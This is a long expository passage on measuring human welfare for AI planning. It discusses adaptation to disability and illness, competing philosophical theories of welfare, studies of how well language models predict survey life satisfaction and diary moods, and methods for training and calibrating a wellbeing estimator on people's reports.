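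The evidence favors real adaptation that outsiders fail to foresee, though some doubt remains about scales. But real adaptation has odd consequences for an estimator. *Happily hopeless* (Smith, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) followed people for six months after a colostomy, an operation that reroutes the bowel to an opening in the belly, where a bag collects the waste. People with permanent colostomies adapted better than those who could expect a reversal, presumably because hope kept the second group from settling into their new lives. An estimator trained on such reports could score a permanent colostomy as better than a temporary one, though hardly anyone would choose the permanent one.

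### What patients would give up to be well

A planner that measured welfare by the dialysis patients' moods would assign little value to curing them, beyond any years of life the cure added. Patients value a cure far more highly. Loewenstein and Ubel's team asked people with colostomies how much time they would give up, if they had ten years to live, to have normal bowels for the rest. The median answer was 18 months, although their moods were similar to those of people without colostomies. In an older study, many dialysis patients would have given up more than half of their remaining years for working kidneys.

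These answers may rest partly on a mistake. The dialysis patients overestimated how good they would feel if they were healthy, and Dylan Smith and colleagues reported in 2008 that kidney patients expected a transplant to improve their quality of life more than it did. But correcting people's beliefs about mood doesn't seem to change what they would sacrifice. Peter Ubel and colleagues' exercise in thinking about adaptation led people to rate life with a disability more highly, but in a later experiment it had no significant effect on how many years of life people would give up to avoid a disability or what risk of death they would accept. People may want working legs for reasons unrelated to mood, or the exercise may have been too weak to affect such large decisions.

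People who have lived both with and without a condition may not be the best judges of life with it. Smith and colleagues found in 2006 that former colostomy patients valued life with a colostomy less than current patients did. The former patients may have forgotten how well they had coped, or they may have rediscovered what they had been missing.

### Four theories and one patient

Philosophers disagree about what welfare is. Their theories differ on how well off a dialysis patient is if she is in a normal mood and satisfied with her life but would still give up years of it to be healthy.

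| Theory | What makes a life go well | Her loss | Evidence it favors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Pleasure and the absence of suffering | Little or none | Experience sampling, day reconstruction |
| Desire theory | Getting what one wants | Large | Choices and stated trade-offs |
| Life-satisfaction theory | Being satisfied with one's life as a whole | Little or none | Life satisfaction questions |
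| Objective-list theory | Having goods such as health, knowledge and friendship, whether or not one wants or enjoys them | Substantial | Records of health, abilities and opportunities |

Dolan and Kahneman (2008), in *Interpretations Of Utility And Their Implications For The Valuation Of Health*, come closest to the hedonist's recommendation. They argue that preferences are unlikely to provide meaningful data about experiences, and that economists should measure experienced utility more directly. Loewenstein and Ubel object that a government following this advice might treat a rise in paraplegia as neutral. A hedonist can reply that the months before people adapt still count, and so does their families' distress. But if people with paraplegia eventually feel as good as anyone else, a consistent hedonist has to accept that money spent on preventing paraplegia might do more good if it were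 spent on treating depression.

Desire theorists can't accept whatever people choose, because people choose badly even by their own standards. In another study that Loewenstein and Ubel describe, people chose between two operations for colon cancer. Both cured 80% of patients without complications. With the first, the other 20% died. With the second, 16% died and 4% survived with a complication such as a colostomy. More than 90% of people said they preferred each complication to death, yet most chose the operation with more deaths. Many desire theorists therefore count only the desires that a person would have if she were well informed and thinking clearly. Nobody can observe those desires directly, so someone has to decide which choices to treat as mistakes.

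Life-satisfaction theorists face a similar problem. In L. W. Sumner's version from the 1990s, a person's satisfaction counts as welfare only if she is informed about her life and her standards are her own. A survey answer shows how satisfied she is, but not whether she meets either condition. Objective-list theorists don't rely on her attitudes, but they have to defend the items on their list and decide how much each one matters.

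The choice of theory can greatly change how a health budget is spent. The Happier Lives Institute cites a comparison by Paul Dolan and Robert Metcalfe in which people said they would give up about 15% of their remaining life to be cured of some difficulty walking, and the same amount to be cured of moderate anxiety or depression. But the loss of life satisfaction associated with anxiety or depression was ten times as large, and the loss in daily feelings was 18 times as large. A planner using the stated trade-offs would value the two cures equally, while one using life satisfaction would value curing one person of anxiety or depression as much as curing ten people of difficulty walking. Part of the difference is built into the measures, since questions about anxiety and daily feelings partly measure the same thing.

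### Contentment under bad conditions

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argue that people deprived for a long time may learn to want little and be pleased with small mercies. Philosophers call such wants adaptive preferences. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began, in which nearly half of the widowers but under 3% of the widows described themselves as ill or in indifferent health. He thought the widows were, if anything, more deprived than the widowers. Nussbaum describes malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who did not protest their lack of clean water until a government program encouraged them to think about what they were entitled to.

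Such a program could lower the women's life satisfaction, at least until they got the water. An estimator trained on their answers would score the program as a harm. A planner that sent help wherever it raised satisfaction most might also pass over people who had stopped expecting anything better. Sen and Nussbaum would instead judge how people are doing by their capabilities, meaning what they are really able to do and be, such as being well nourished or taking part in public life. Dialysis reduces capabilities even if it leaves mood unchanged, because it takes up much of the week and restricts what patients can eat and drink.

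Adaptation doesn't always hide a loss in this way. In 2002, Paul Menzel and colleagues listed forms of adaptation to illness that range from learning new skills and taking up different activities to lowering one's expectations. In *Evaluating the "Disability Paradox" in Conjunction with Resource Allocation*, Brazier (2005) discusses what their analysis means for dividing up health budgets. Two former runners could both report a wellbeing of 7. If one has taken up wheelchair basketball and loves it, an objective-list theorist can count a gain in friendship and achievement. If the other has stopped seeing her friends and persuaded herself that she never liked them, the theorist would count a loss.

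Daniel Haybron's objection, which he developed in 2007 and 2008, applies even to people who have never been deprived. He argues that someone's life satisfaction depends on how well her life is going and on what she thinks is good enough. Her standard for good enough partly reflects her values, because she may think it ungrateful to complain or complacent to be content. Suppose two cooks have equally pleasant days and have got about the same amount of what they want from life. One thinks anyone with a roof and a job should be thankful and rates her satisfaction 9, while the other thinks people should always strive for more and rates hers 6. Correcting for how they use the scale wouldn't remove the difference, because both may be using it correctly and really be satisfied to different degrees.

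Comparing large groups doesn't remove the problem if the event itself changes people's standards. A man who survives a heart attack may become so grateful to be alive that he reports a higher score than before, even though he can do less and is in pain more often. Experience sampling would avoid much of Haybron's problem, because people can say they feel cheerful without deciding whether their lives are good enough.

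### Why outsiders are no more objective

Relying on healthy outsiders may not solve the problem that contented people may be wrong about their welfare, because healthy people have adapted to being healthy, just as patients have adapted to being ill. Lacey, Fagerlin and colleagues, in *It must be awful for them*, argue that the gap between patients' and outsiders' ratings casts doubt on the objectivity of both groups. They found that raters' answers were affected by their own health relative to the conditions they were rating. In *Perceptions of the impact of disability and impairment on health*, young able-bodied people also rated an impairment differently depending on whether the description said the person had adapted to it, for example with assistive technology.

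Pleasantness judgments are also open to Sen's objection to contented reports, that feelings aren't all that matters, because a rater who judges which scenario is more pleasant is judging feelings too. Such judgments are a poor measure for a hedonist, because they are often inaccurate, and for an objective-list theorist, because raters are answering the wrong question. Raters may still rank paraplegia where an objective-list theorist would, if their dread of losing the use of their legs affects their guess about mood. A developer who wants an estimator to account for lost abilities would do better to ask raters about abilities.

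Disabled people have a separate objection to the appeal to adaptive preferences. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes argues that treating a disabled person's contentment as a symptom of deprivation assumes that disability is bad for her, which is the point in dispute. The review *Preference-based measures of health-related quality of life in congenital mobility impairment* describes young wheelchair users who defined quality of life partly by achievement, independence and the ability to adapt, none of which the standard health questionnaires measure explicitly. It also notes that people born with a disability adapt better than those who acquire one later. Many people born with a disability have no earlier life without it to compare with, so a difference in reported wellbeing between the two groups needn't mean that either is deceiving itself.

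The estimator's score for disability also affects whose lives a planner saves. Suppose it scores a year with paraplegia at 6 and a year without it at 8, with the neutral point at 0. A rescue that gives someone ten more years of life is then worth 60 WELLBYs if they have paraplegia and 80 if they don't. Many people consider this difference unjust discrimination. If the estimator scores both years at 8, the two lives count equally, but preventing paraplegia is worth only the wellbeing people would lose before they adapt. No single score for the condition avoids both results. A planner could ignore disability when deciding whom to rescue and take account of it when deciding what to prevent, but its designers would have to add that moral rule.

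### What people choose when they expect to be less happy

If people always chose what they expected to make them happiest, hedonism and desire theory would disagree only when those expectations were wrong. In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested whether people choose this way by asking them about pairs of imagined options. In one pair, the first job paid $80,000 a year and allowed about 7.5 hours of sleep a night, while the second paid $140,000 but had unusual hours. People said which job they would choose and which they thought would give them higher subjective wellbeing.

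People usually said they would choose the option they expected to bring them more subjective wellbeing, in roughly five cases out of six. The exceptions were systematic. Even when expected wellbeing was the same, choices also depended on how people thought an option would affect their sense of purpose, their control over their lives, their family's happiness and their social status. In a later study, Benjamin and colleagues compared how more than 500 medical students had ranked hospital training posts in their real applications with how happy and how satisfied with their lives they expected to be in each. Expected life satisfaction matched the trade-offs in their applications better than expected happiness did, though neither matched them fully.

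UCLA Anderson Review's *The Unhappy Quest for a Happiness Index* raises the possibility that such choices aren't mistakes. This is plausible for the medical students, who had thought hard about their applications and had a lot at stake. It also means a desire theorist without data on choices should prefer life satisfaction to reports of mood. But both studies measured expected wellbeing, so they show what people want, not whether people correctly predicted how they would feel.

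It can be hard to tell a considered value from a mistake. Loewenstein and colleagues asked people to compare two patients' lives, one of which had a much better final month, with less pain, more control and more support for the family. In at least one comparison, three quarters were willing to shorten a healthy life to improve its last month. The median person would give up 8.3 months for a last month that was better in every respect. People may care about how a life ends, in which case adding up its moments leaves something out. Or they may have neglected duration, as the colonoscopy patients did when they remembered their procedure.

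### Weighting many aspects of wellbeing

In 2014, Benjamin and colleagues proposed an index that covers much more than happiness. They compiled a list of 136 aspects of wellbeing from work in psychology, philosophy and economics, and asked about 4,600 Americans to choose between options that were better in some aspects and worse in others. The choices show how much each aspect matters to people. If someone is indifferent between two extra points of purpose and one extra point of happiness, a point of purpose gets half the weight. For a small change, the index moves by

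ΔW = w₁Δa₁ + w₂Δa₂ + … + wₙΔaₙ

where Δaₖ is the change in aspect k and wₖ is its weight. Suppose the weights are 1 for happiness, 0.8 for security and 0.5 for purpose. If losing her job lowers the cook's happiness by 0.5 points, her security by 3 and her purpose by 1, she loses 0.5 + 2.4 + 0.5 = 3.4 points. A measure of happiness alone would have captured only 0.5 of that.

Happiness and life satisfaction had high weights in the study, but so did aspects related to family, health, security, values and freedom. An index of this kind could capture the losses dialysis causes even when a patient's mood is normal. Unlike a single rating, it would also let a developer see which part of the patient's life had changed.

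The list has to be complete without counting anything twice. If it included both "financial security" and "not worrying about money", the cook's loss would be counted twice. The choices were also hypothetical, and some people may have chosen what they thought they ought to value. The index also relies on one theory of welfare, the desire theory, because its weights come from what people want. Adaptive preferences can therefore affect it too. A woman who has given up hope of an education may give education little weight, whereas Nussbaum would count it whatever the woman said.

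### Disagreements that data can't settle

More data could resolve much of the dispute about disability. Researchers could ask the same people to rate a fixed set of circumstances before and after falling ill, to find out whether they had begun to use the rating scale differently. They could ask patients how they had adapted, which would help distinguish adapting through new skills and friendships from adapting by giving up hopes. They could check whether people still make the same sacrifices for health once they have accurate beliefs about their future moods. Asking people more often how they feel would help capture short bursts of grief or pain.

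But suppose such research established that dialysis patients feel as good and are as satisfied as healthy people, that they know exactly what being healthy would be like, and that they would still give up a year of life to be healthy. A hedonist would conclude that dialysis doesn't reduce their welfare while they are on it, and a desire theorist would conclude that it reduces their welfare a great deal. Since they would agree on every fact about the patients, their only disagreement would be about what welfare is. The economist Marc Fleurbaey and colleagues, whom the Happier Lives Institute quotes, accept that people's reports may well be comparable, but argue that making something easier to measure gives no new reason to treat it as the goal.

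The Gradient's *We Need Positive Visions for AI Grounded in Wellbeing* argues that AI developers can use imperfect measures without first settling what wellbeing is. That is reasonable for severe depression or constant pain, which are bad for people on all four theories. But how bad paraplegia, deafness or a permanent colostomy is for someone depends on the theory, so a developer who trains an estimator on a single measure has in effect chosen one. Recording people's feelings, life satisfaction, abilities and preferences separately would at least let others see that choice and change it without collecting the data again.

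## How well language models predict reported wellbeing

Recording feelings, satisfaction, abilities and preferences separately would take many surveys, so a developer might hope to get some of the answers from a language model. Language models agree well with raters about which of two written scenarios is more pleasant, but the raters only imagined the events. Predicting what people report about their own lives is a harder test, which researchers have tried with life satisfaction in national surveys and moods in diaries.

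### Predicting the answers of 64,000 people

Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating human well-being with large language models*, had four language models (GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 3 27B) predict people's life satisfaction from their other answers to the World Values Survey. They randomly selected 1,000 respondents from each of 64 countries and gave the models a short profile of each person, with details such as age, country, education, health, income group and how much freedom the person felt they had.

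The study's preprint, *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being* (2025), reports that GPT's and Llama's predictions were off by an average of 1.57 points, Gemma's by 1.80, and Claude's by an amount in between. Predictions from an ordinary linear regression were off by an average of 1.37.

The regression had a large advantage because the researchers fitted it to the life satisfaction answers of 80% of the sample, about 51,000 people, and tested it on the rest. It could learn how satisfied people in each country were and how much each circumstance mattered. The language models saw none of these answers and relied on associations in their training text. The comparison therefore shows the value of survey answers more than it shows which type of model is better. In *Predicting life satisfaction using machine learning and explainable AI* (2025), medical language models and conventional machine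 learning did equally well on a Danish survey of 19,000 people. Both were right about 94% of the time but scored only 73% on a measure that counts rare answers as heavily as common ones.

Two rough benchmarks help to interpret these errors. Answers to the World Values Survey question have a standard deviation of about 2.2 points. If they followed a bell curve, guessing the overall average for everyone would miss by about 1.75 points on average. At a reliability of 0.6, noise alone would make even a perfect model miss by about 1.1 points. The regression's error is a little over half of the way from 1.75 down to 1.1, and the errors of GPT and Llama are a little over a quarter of the way. Gemma does no better than the fixed guess, although its predictions could still rank people roughly correctly if most of them were too high or too low by a similar amount.

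The survey's scale runs from 1 to 10, but the researchers asked the models for a number from 0 to 10. This flaw probably made little difference. If the ends of the two scales mean the same thing, a model's 7 corresponds to 7.3 in the survey, and that shift is too small to explain much of the gap.

### Whose satisfaction the models get wrong

All the predictions, including the regression's, were least accurate for people who had answered 4 or lower, most accurate for people who had answered 6 to 8, and less accurate again near 10. This problem was more severe for the language models than for the regression. A planner that wants to help the worst off would therefore get its least accurate information about those people.

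Pataranutaporn and colleagues also compared the weight of each factor in the models' predictions with its weight in people's answers. The models gave too much weight to unemployment, poor health and the importance people attach to democracy, and all except Claude gave too much to education. They gave too little weight to income and to people's sense of freedom. The researchers suggest that the models reflect what people write about. Articles often present education as the way to a good life, for example, but education is only weakly related to life satisfaction among people with similar incomes, jobs and family circumstances.

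Errors in opposite directions are hard to correct by anchoring. Suppose an estimator puts the harm of unemployment at twice its real size and the benefit of control over one's working hours at half. Halving all its scores would correct the first error but leave the benefit of control at a quarter of its real size. No change of unit would therefore make the comparison fair if the catering firm's system had to choose between keeping the cook and letting all the staff plan their own shifts.

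The models also made countries look too similar. After adjustment for people's circumstances, average life satisfaction in the survey ranged from 2.1 points below the US level to 1.0 above it. The models' estimates mostly stayed within half a point of the US level, and Llama's within 0.2, even though every profile named the person's country. The models underestimated how satisfied Mexicans, Colombians and Peruvians say they are, and overestimated satisfaction among Ethiopians, Iraqis and Zimbabweans.

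Some of these errors may lie in the survey. People in different countries may use the scale differently, so a model that predicts smaller differences could be wrong about the answers but closer to the truth about wellbeing. *Large Language Models Substantially Compress Well-Being Dispersion* (Powdthavee, 2026) also reports that many Iraqis' answers about life satisfaction and income are nearly identical, which may mean something went wrong in collecting or recording them.

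The models also made an error about differences within countries that scale use can't easily explain. Life satisfaction rises more steeply with income in less developed countries than in more developed ones, but the models predicted nearly the same slope in both. If the slopes reflect real effects of income, a planner relying on these models would underestimate the benefit of giving cash to poor households in poor countries. The models' errors were also larger in countries with lower incomes and less internet access, which presumably contribute less of the text that models learn from.

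Adding facts to the prompt helped only partly. The researchers gave Claude the general finding that average life satisfaction is typically lower in sub-Saharan Africa than in most other regions. Without it, Claude had predicted that people in Ethiopia, Kenya, Nigeria and Zimbabwe would be about as satisfied as similar Americans, or more satisfied. With it, Claude predicted that they would be less satisfied, but the predicted gap was still too small. The predictions for Latin America and other regions also changed, even though the added text was about Africa.

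### Unicorn voices and dinosaur companions

Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested how models extend a finding to new cases by using an AI model to write fake research papers. Some of the papers reported that people who listen to unicorn voices every day are more satisfied with their lives, and that people with a dinosaur companion are less satisfied. The researchers added the papers to the models' prompts and asked the models to predict the life satisfaction of people who did one of these things or something in between, such as hearing messages from mythical beings or keeping an ancient dragon as a pet.

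GPT's and Gemma's predictions fell steadily as the activity moved from unicorn voices towards dinosaur companions, including for activities the papers hadn't mentioned. Llama's changed less regularly, and Claude's changed too little to rule out chance. When the researchers swapped the two effects in the papers, the slopes reversed. Fake papers about unrelated inventions produced no slope.

The researchers conclude that models rely on similar wording instead of understanding. The experiment doesn't fully support this, because it has no correct answer that a model with better understanding would have given. Someone who believed that unicorn voices make people happier might sensibly expect fairy whispers to do the same. The researchers expected a sound model to leave its predictions unchanged for activities outside the papers, but by that standard most useful generalization would be an error.

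The risk for a welfare estimator remains, since similar sentences can describe very different events. "Anna left her husband" and "Anna's husband left her" share nearly all their words, but Anna may feel relieved in one case and devastated in the other. A test with real events of this kind would be more informative than one with unicorns, because researchers could compare the predictions with what people in both situations report.

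### Why predictions are too similar

In September 2026, Powdthavee ran a larger test of six newer models, using profiles of 93,901 people from 66 countries and territories. The profiles contained dozens of details, including recent hardship, trust in the police and neighborhood safety. Powdthavee instructed the models to give each person's most likely answer as a whole number from 1 to 10.

The table shows the average standard deviation of life satisfaction within each of ten income groups and how much satisfaction rises from one income group to the next.

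| | Reasoning before the answer | Spread within income groups | Rise per income group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's own answers | | 2.17 | 0.217 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Default setting | 1.64 | 0.240 |
| Gemma 4 31B | No setting chosen | 1.02 | 0.239 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Off | 0.98 | 0.249 |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | Off | 0.95 | 0.284 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No setting chosen | 0.90 | 0.262 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Off | 0.86 | 0.256 |

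The models slightly exaggerated how much satisfaction rises with income. From the lowest income group to the highest, people's answers rose by about 2.0 points and the predictions by 2.2 to 2.6. This is compatible with the earlier finding that models give income too little weight, because that study compared people whose other circumstances were alike, whereas these figures also reflect everything that tends to go with a high income. A model that overrates education, for example, can predict too much satisfaction for rich people, who tend to be better educated, even if it underrates income itself.

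Within income groups, the predictions of five of the six models had less than half the spread of people's answers. Some loss of spread is unavoidable when a model gives one guess per person. Let y be a person's answer, x their profile, and ŷ the average answer of everyone with the same profile. On average, ŷ is the guess with the smallest squared error. The variance of people's answers has two parts:

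var(y) = var(ŷ) + mean of var(y | x)

The second part is the variation among people with identical profiles, which a single guess per profile cannot reproduce. If profiles explain a share R² of the variance in answers, the best guesses have a standard deviation of only R times that of the answers. With an R² of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 2.17 points for the answers, the best guesses have a standard deviation of about 1.08 points. Powdthavee found that predictions from regressions fitted to the survey's own answers also had too little spread.

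By this standard, Gemini's wider spread isn't necessarily an advantage. A spread of 1.64 would be right if the profiles explained 57% of the variation in answers. With a reliability of 0.6, that is nearly all of the variation that isn't noise, so many of Gemini's guesses were probably too extreme. GPT's spread of 0.86 would be right if the profiles explained 16%, which may be too narrow. When a model gives single guesses, their spread should match how much of the variation it can predict, not the spread of the human answers.

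Compression does little harm if a planner needs only averages, but it matters a lot if the planner has to count people in trouble. If answers followed a bell curve with a mean of 7 and a standard deviation of 2.2, about 6% of people would answer 3 or lower. With a standard deviation of 0.9, only about one person in 20,000 would, so a planner that gave priority to very dissatisfied people would find almost nobody to help. Developers could ask a model for the probability of each answer instead of a single number. Powdthavee cites evidence that models describe the distribution of a group's answers better than they reproduce it.

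The models largely reproduced which groups vary most. In people's answers, the spread in the lowest income group is about 45% above the average for all groups, and the spread in the seventh income group is 15% below it. In Claude's predictions, the spread in these groups is 58% above and 17% below Claude's own average. All six models also predicted more variation among unemployed people than employed people, and more among people who feel little control over their lives than among those who feel more. None matched the human pattern exactly. Researchers could use such predictions to decide which groups to interview, but not to estimate how many people in a group are badly off.

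These results may not apply to models that reason before they answer. Three of the six ran with reasoning turned off, and GPT, Claude and DeepSeek could produce only 16 tokens, or a few words, so they couldn't work through a profile before answering. Gemini, which ran on its default setting, had by far the widest spread, but one model isn't enough to show that reasoning was the cause.

### How the question changes the rating

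A model's score for an event can also depend on what else is in the prompt. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Marks and Vollberg (2026) asked models how happy or unhappy they would be, from −50 to +50, if they won or lost sums between £0.20 and £12. The models answered in the first person, so the study doesn't directly test how well they predict people's feelings, and Marks and Vollberg don't treat the answers as evidence that models feel anything. But a developer who gets scenario scores from a language model needs to know whether the wording and format of the request can change those scores.

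Researchers fitted a curve to ratings of sums of money, in which a sum of x pounds gets a rating of β·x^ρ. If ρ is 1, the rating is proportional to the sum, and at lower values the size of the sum matters less. When nine chatbots rated each sum in a separate prompt, ρ was between 0.01 and 0.37, and even small sums often got a rating near the end of the scale. A sum 60 times as large gets a rating only 2.3 times as strong if ρ is 0.2, compared with about 37 times as strong if ρ is 0.88, a standard estimate from people's choices.

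Eight of the nine chatbots also reacted more strongly to gains than to equal losses, whereas people in a similar experiment rated the two about equally. Gemini 3 Flash rated gains of £6 to £12 at about +50 and losses of the same size at about −25. A planner that added up such ratings could take £10 from one person, give it to another and record a benefit of 25 points, then record another 25 for giving it back. Marks and Vollberg suggest that the imbalance may come from human language, in which positive emotion words are more common than negative ones. An older model not trained as a chatbot showed the same imbalance, which fits that explanation.

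Two of the models, GPT-5 nano and Kimi K2.5, also rated all the sums together in one prompt. Their ratings became almost proportional to the sums, with ρ between 0.87 and 0.98, and the preference for gains disappeared or reversed. When the models rated the sums one at a time but could refer to their earlier ratings, ρ was between 0.34 and 0.56. A version of the experiment about share prices gave similar results. People's judgments also change when they see options side by side, as with Hsee's secondhand dictionaries.

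The choice of format can reverse a planner's decision. At a ρ of 0.2, three people losing 20p each outweigh one person losing £12, but at 0.95 it takes 49 people losing 20p to do so. The study doesn't show which result is closer to how people would feel. The straighter line at 0.95 isn't necessarily better, because a model with the whole list in its prompt could produce it just by rescaling the amounts of money.

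### Moods from diaries, phones and chats

Researchers who predict momentary moods can give a model information from the same day. Wang, Nepal and colleagues (2026), in *PULSE*, did this for 50 cancer survivors. Over five weeks, participants answered prompts three times a day and wrote short diary entries about what was affecting their feelings, while their phones recorded movement, sleep and screen use. The models had to predict whether a person's positive or negative feelings were high compared with their usual level.

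PULSE gives Claude Sonnet 4.6 tools to search the phone data, compare a day with the person's normal behavior, and look up other patients in similar situations and the moods they reported. The researchers compared PULSE with the same model answering once from a fixed summary, and with a small text classifier they trained on about 16,000 entries by other patients. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the share of high moods and the share of other moods that a method identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.5.

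| Method | Information about the moment | Positive feeling | Negative feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude with a fixed summary | Phone data | 0.502 | 0.510 |
| Claude with a fixed summary | Phone data and diary | 0.530 | 0.666 |
| PULSE | Phone data | 0.595 | 0.591 |
| PULSE | Phone data and diary | 0.720 | 0.716 |
| Trained text classifier | Diary | 0.693 | 0.679 |

CALLM, an earlier system that gives a language model the diary entry and similar entries by other patients, scored 0.641 for negative feeling on the same 50 people. The small trained classifier scored higher and came close to PULSE, which processes about 88,000 tokens of text for each prediction. As in the life satisfaction study, a simple method trained on people's reports was hard to beat.

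Predicting mood from a diary is also easier than scoring a scenario. Someone who writes that she spent the morning worrying about a scan has nearly stated her mood, whereas a scenario would include only the fact that she had a scan. Without the diary, PULSE was only moderately better than guessing. The test also left out prompts that people ignored, and their moods at those times may have been different.

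PULSE was much worse at estimating how strong a feeling was. Its average prediction for negative feeling was 6.2 on the study's scale, but people reported an average of 3.2. Its predictions of positive feeling varied less than people's reports, with a standard deviation of 4.7 compared with 8.1. Across its predictions of mood, whether people wanted support and whether they had time for it, PULSE was right 67% of the time when it reported low confidence and 83% of the time when it reported high confidence. A planner could therefore use its stated confidence to decide which cases to refer to a person.

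The tone of people's writing also contains information about how they feel. Heffner, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence*, had 193 people write for a minute on each of 12 topics, such as gratitude and hurt feelings, and rate their happiness after each one. A language model scored the tone of each text, and the researchers converted the scores into predicted happiness using a formula fitted to a different group, who had discussed the same topics with a chatbot. The predictions correlated at 0.47 with people's average happiness. Everyone in the writing group covered all 12 topics, so differences in topic can't explain the correlation. But a developer can't use the person's own tone when a rater or another model has written the scenario.

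Naming the particular emotion is harder. In *Fluent but Unfeeling*, Shu, Joshi and colleagues (2025) hid the words people used for their own feelings in more than 33,000 Reddit posts and tested whether 14 language models, including GPT-4o, could fill them in. The models' accuracy on the exact word was low, though some identified the basic emotion behind it. Matching the exact word is a strict standard, since someone who wrote "panicked" could as easily have written "terrified".

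### Levels, rankings and effects

Developers who need to know how satisfied a population is should survey some of its members. The models' errors differ between countries and between kinds of feeling, so no general correction would remove them. If people's answers have a standard deviation of 2.2 points, a small survey of 400 randomly chosen people estimates the average to within about 0.2 points.

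Models are more useful for rankings, at least of people. They usually predict higher satisfaction for groups that are more satisfied, such as people with higher incomes or better health, and PULSE could often distinguish a person's better moments from worse ones. They are less reliable at ranking circumstances by importance. A model that overrates education and underrates freedom could predict fairly well who is satisfied, because educated people often have more freedom, but still recommend the wrong policy.

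Predicting who is satisfied also doesn't show that a model can predict how an action would change someone's satisfaction. Suppose a model predicts that unemployed cooks are one point less satisfied than employed cooks. Part of that gap may be due to selection, meaning that the people who became unemployed were already less satisfied. Even a model that predicted every survey answer perfectly would include that part. A developer might instead take one employed cook's profile and change only the word "employed". But if the profile still says that she has no money troubles and feels in control of her life, the prediction will leave out much of the harm unemployment does.

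In Powdthavee's study, Claude's predictions rose by 0.262 points per income group when he compared different people, but by 0.154 when he changed only the income in a person's profile. Neither figure estimates the effect of a pay raise, because a raise would change some of the other details in the profile, such as whether the person can afford medicine, but not others, such as her education.

Most evidence on whether models can predict effects comes from research on other topics. Powdthavee cites a 2026 study by Ashokkumar and colleagues in which language models put the results of social science experiments in roughly the right order but misjudged their size. He also cites Li and Ji, who found only a weak relationship between how realistic a model's simulated answers looked and how well it estimated the effects of experiments. Accurate predictions of life satisfaction therefore give little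 reason to trust a model's estimate of how losing a job affects someone. A developer would have to check such estimates against measured effects, such as those from panels, lotteries and cash transfer trials.

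## Training, calibrating and testing an estimator on wellbeing data

Researchers haven't measured the effects of enough events to train an estimator, but a few dozen measured effects are enough to calibrate and test one. Most of the training data would have to come from people's ratings of their own days and from surveys of the same people before and after an event. These data take more work to use than pleasantness judgments, because each label comes from a real person whose life the text only partly describes.

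### Turning reports into training examples

An invented example from a day reconstruction reads: "Waiter, 34, lives with her partner. Friday, 6 to 10 pm: unplanned late shift, after she had arranged dinner with friends." The label is her own rating of those four hours. The description must leave out how she felt. Otherwise the model would learn to spot unhappy language instead of bad situations, and would do badly on the plain descriptions a planner gives it.

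Surveys store answers as numbers, so someone has to write the descriptions. For a Google DeepMind trial of personalized relationship advice, reported in *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn each participant's questionnaire into a short profile. A 4 out of 5 might become "often stays on task". An estimator's developer could convert panel surveys in the same way, though the text would be less precise than the scores.

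For a life event, the label is the change in a person's answer minus the average change among similar people who didn't experience the event. If a woman's life satisfaction fell by 0.8 points after she lost her job, and fell by an average of 0.1 among similar women who kept theirs, her label is −0.7. A single label is mostly noise. But a model trained to minimize the squared error, Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))², does best by predicting the average label for each description, and random noise largely cancels out in an average over many people.

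Noise does more damage if the developer keeps only the order of two ratings, as in the ranking datasets. If episode ratings are as noisy as life satisfaction answers, two episodes that truly differ by one point will be ranked in the wrong order about 29% of the time, and two that differ by three points about 5% of the time. Keeping the ratings and subtracting each person's average, as in the panel studies, works better. But subtracting the average removes the effect of anything that lasted throughout the study, such as a chronic illness, so those effects have to be estimated from other data.

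Two waiters may rate the same late shift very differently if one of them badly needs the money. Adding facts about people's lives helps a model tell such cases apart, but also makes people easier to identify. Neighbors could recognize a cook in a village of 900 whose husband died in May, even without her name. Developers can replace exact ages and places with ranges and leave out rare combinations of details. They can also use differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that including any one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. With ε = 1, that factor is about 2.7. The noise hides rare events more than common ones, so the estimator would learn least about unusual misfortunes.

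Akbulut and colleagues let participants request deletion of their survey answers and chat logs after the study. A developer can't easily remove data from a model that has already learned from it, so the deadline for withdrawing should come before training starts. Some people won't share their data at all. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, asked trial participants for records of how much they used ChatGPT, and 326 of the 442 who answered the final survey agreed. People would probably be more reluctant to share a diary of their divorce, and those who agreed might be unusual.

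Because good labels are scarce, a developer may want to combine them with labels that are easier to collect. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) describes a system that learns from plentiful clicks, likes and skips together with a small number of questionnaire answers. An estimator could likewise learn first from raters' pleasantness rankings and then adjust to reports of experience. For kinds of event without reports, it would keep the raters' mistakes, so the developer should record which kinds the reports cover.

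### Fitting scores to measured effects

With more than two measured effects as anchors, a straight line will rarely pass through all of them, and the developer has to find the line that fits best. For scores s and measured effects e, the least-squares line is a·s + b, where

a = Σ(s − s̄)(e − ē) / Σ(s − s̄)² and b = ē − a·s̄,

and s̄ and ē are the averages. In the following invented example, s̄ is −0.75 and ē is −0.3, so a is 5.4/54.75, or 0.099, and b is −0.23. Effects are in points of life satisfaction.

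| Event | Score | Measured effect | Fitted line | Line through zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6 | −0.6 | −0.82 | −0.66 |
| B | −2 | −0.9 | −0.42 | −0.22 |
| C | +1 | +0.1 | −0.13 | +0.11 |
| D | +4 | +0.2 | +0.17 | +0.44 |

The estimator orders five of the six pairs (83%) correctly, slightly better than the best model of 2020 did on the ordinary ETHICS test. But the fitted line estimates the harm of B at half its true size and counts C, which helps people, as a harm. A planner using it would protect people from A before B and would try to prevent C.

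Ranking accuracy doesn't measure how serious these errors are. Putting A below B counts as one mistake whether B is slightly worse than A or ten times as bad, and the sign of C doesn't affect the score. Four events are also very few, since a random ordering would get at least five of the six pairs right one time in six.

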